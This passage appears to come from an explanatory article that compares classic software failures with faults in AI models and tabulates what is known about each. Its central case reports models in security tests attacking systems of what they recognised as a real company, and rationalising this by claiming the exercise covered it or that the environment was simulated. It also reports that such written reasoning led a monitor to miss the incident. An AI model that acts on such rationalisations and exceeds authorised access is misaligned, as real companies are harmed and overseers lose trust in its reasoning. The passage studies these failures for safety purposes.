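The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, extra proof that the company was real made little difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so its good decision may have been luck. The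 simulation of Ariane 5 could show what the rocket's software would do on a given flight, but these replays show only how likely a model is to act in a certain way.

Internal evidence added little. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the surroundings were real. Other descriptions said that the model was building a justification for continuing, but it was writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may only have reflected the text. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

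Anthropic also looked for the cause of the fault in training and found no single one. Similar biased reasoning appeared in training records but didn't become more common as training went on. In an experiment, adding more exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning, which may be why newer models do better.

To see whether they do, Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models took these actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the test can't show how they would behave if the systems were real. In one replay, Opus 5 did worse than the original model, backing down less often.

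New monitoring systems are a more reliable safeguard for now. Anthropic reports that monitors which block actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the written reasoning led it to classify the events as not real.

### The cases against the four questions

The table lists the test incidents as two failures, one in the environment and one in the models. A dash marks a question without an answer.

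| Failure | Where | Why there | When again | Whether the repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | One number conversion | A limit that held only for Ariane 4 | When the number passes 32,767 with the code running | Testable by simulation |
| Cloudflare | A query and an unhandled error | The query assumed one visible database | When the list passes 200 traits | Yes, for this fault |
| Invented paper | Known-name and "can't answer" features | The signal tracks names rather than facts | Roughly, for familiar names with missing facts | — |
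| Bad advice that spreads | Ten features, mainly the toxic persona | Probably a character learned earlier | Roughly, from the share of bad data | Mostly, on the tests used |
| Wrong language | A signal for the user's supposed language | Mismatched training records | — | — |
| Ignored tool result | An answer worked out beforehand | It outweighed the tool's answer | — | — |
| Open test environment | Network settings | Misconfiguration | When an environment isn't sealed | Testable by trying to connect |
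| The models' conduct in the tests | — | — | Only as rates in replays and simulations | Partly, in simulations |

All seven empty cells belong to trained networks. For the invented paper, the empty cell is whether any repair works. For the wrong-language replies and the ignored tool result, nobody has shown when the fault will recur or that a repair removes it. For the models' conduct in the security tests, the empty cells are where in the network the fault arose and why it arose there.
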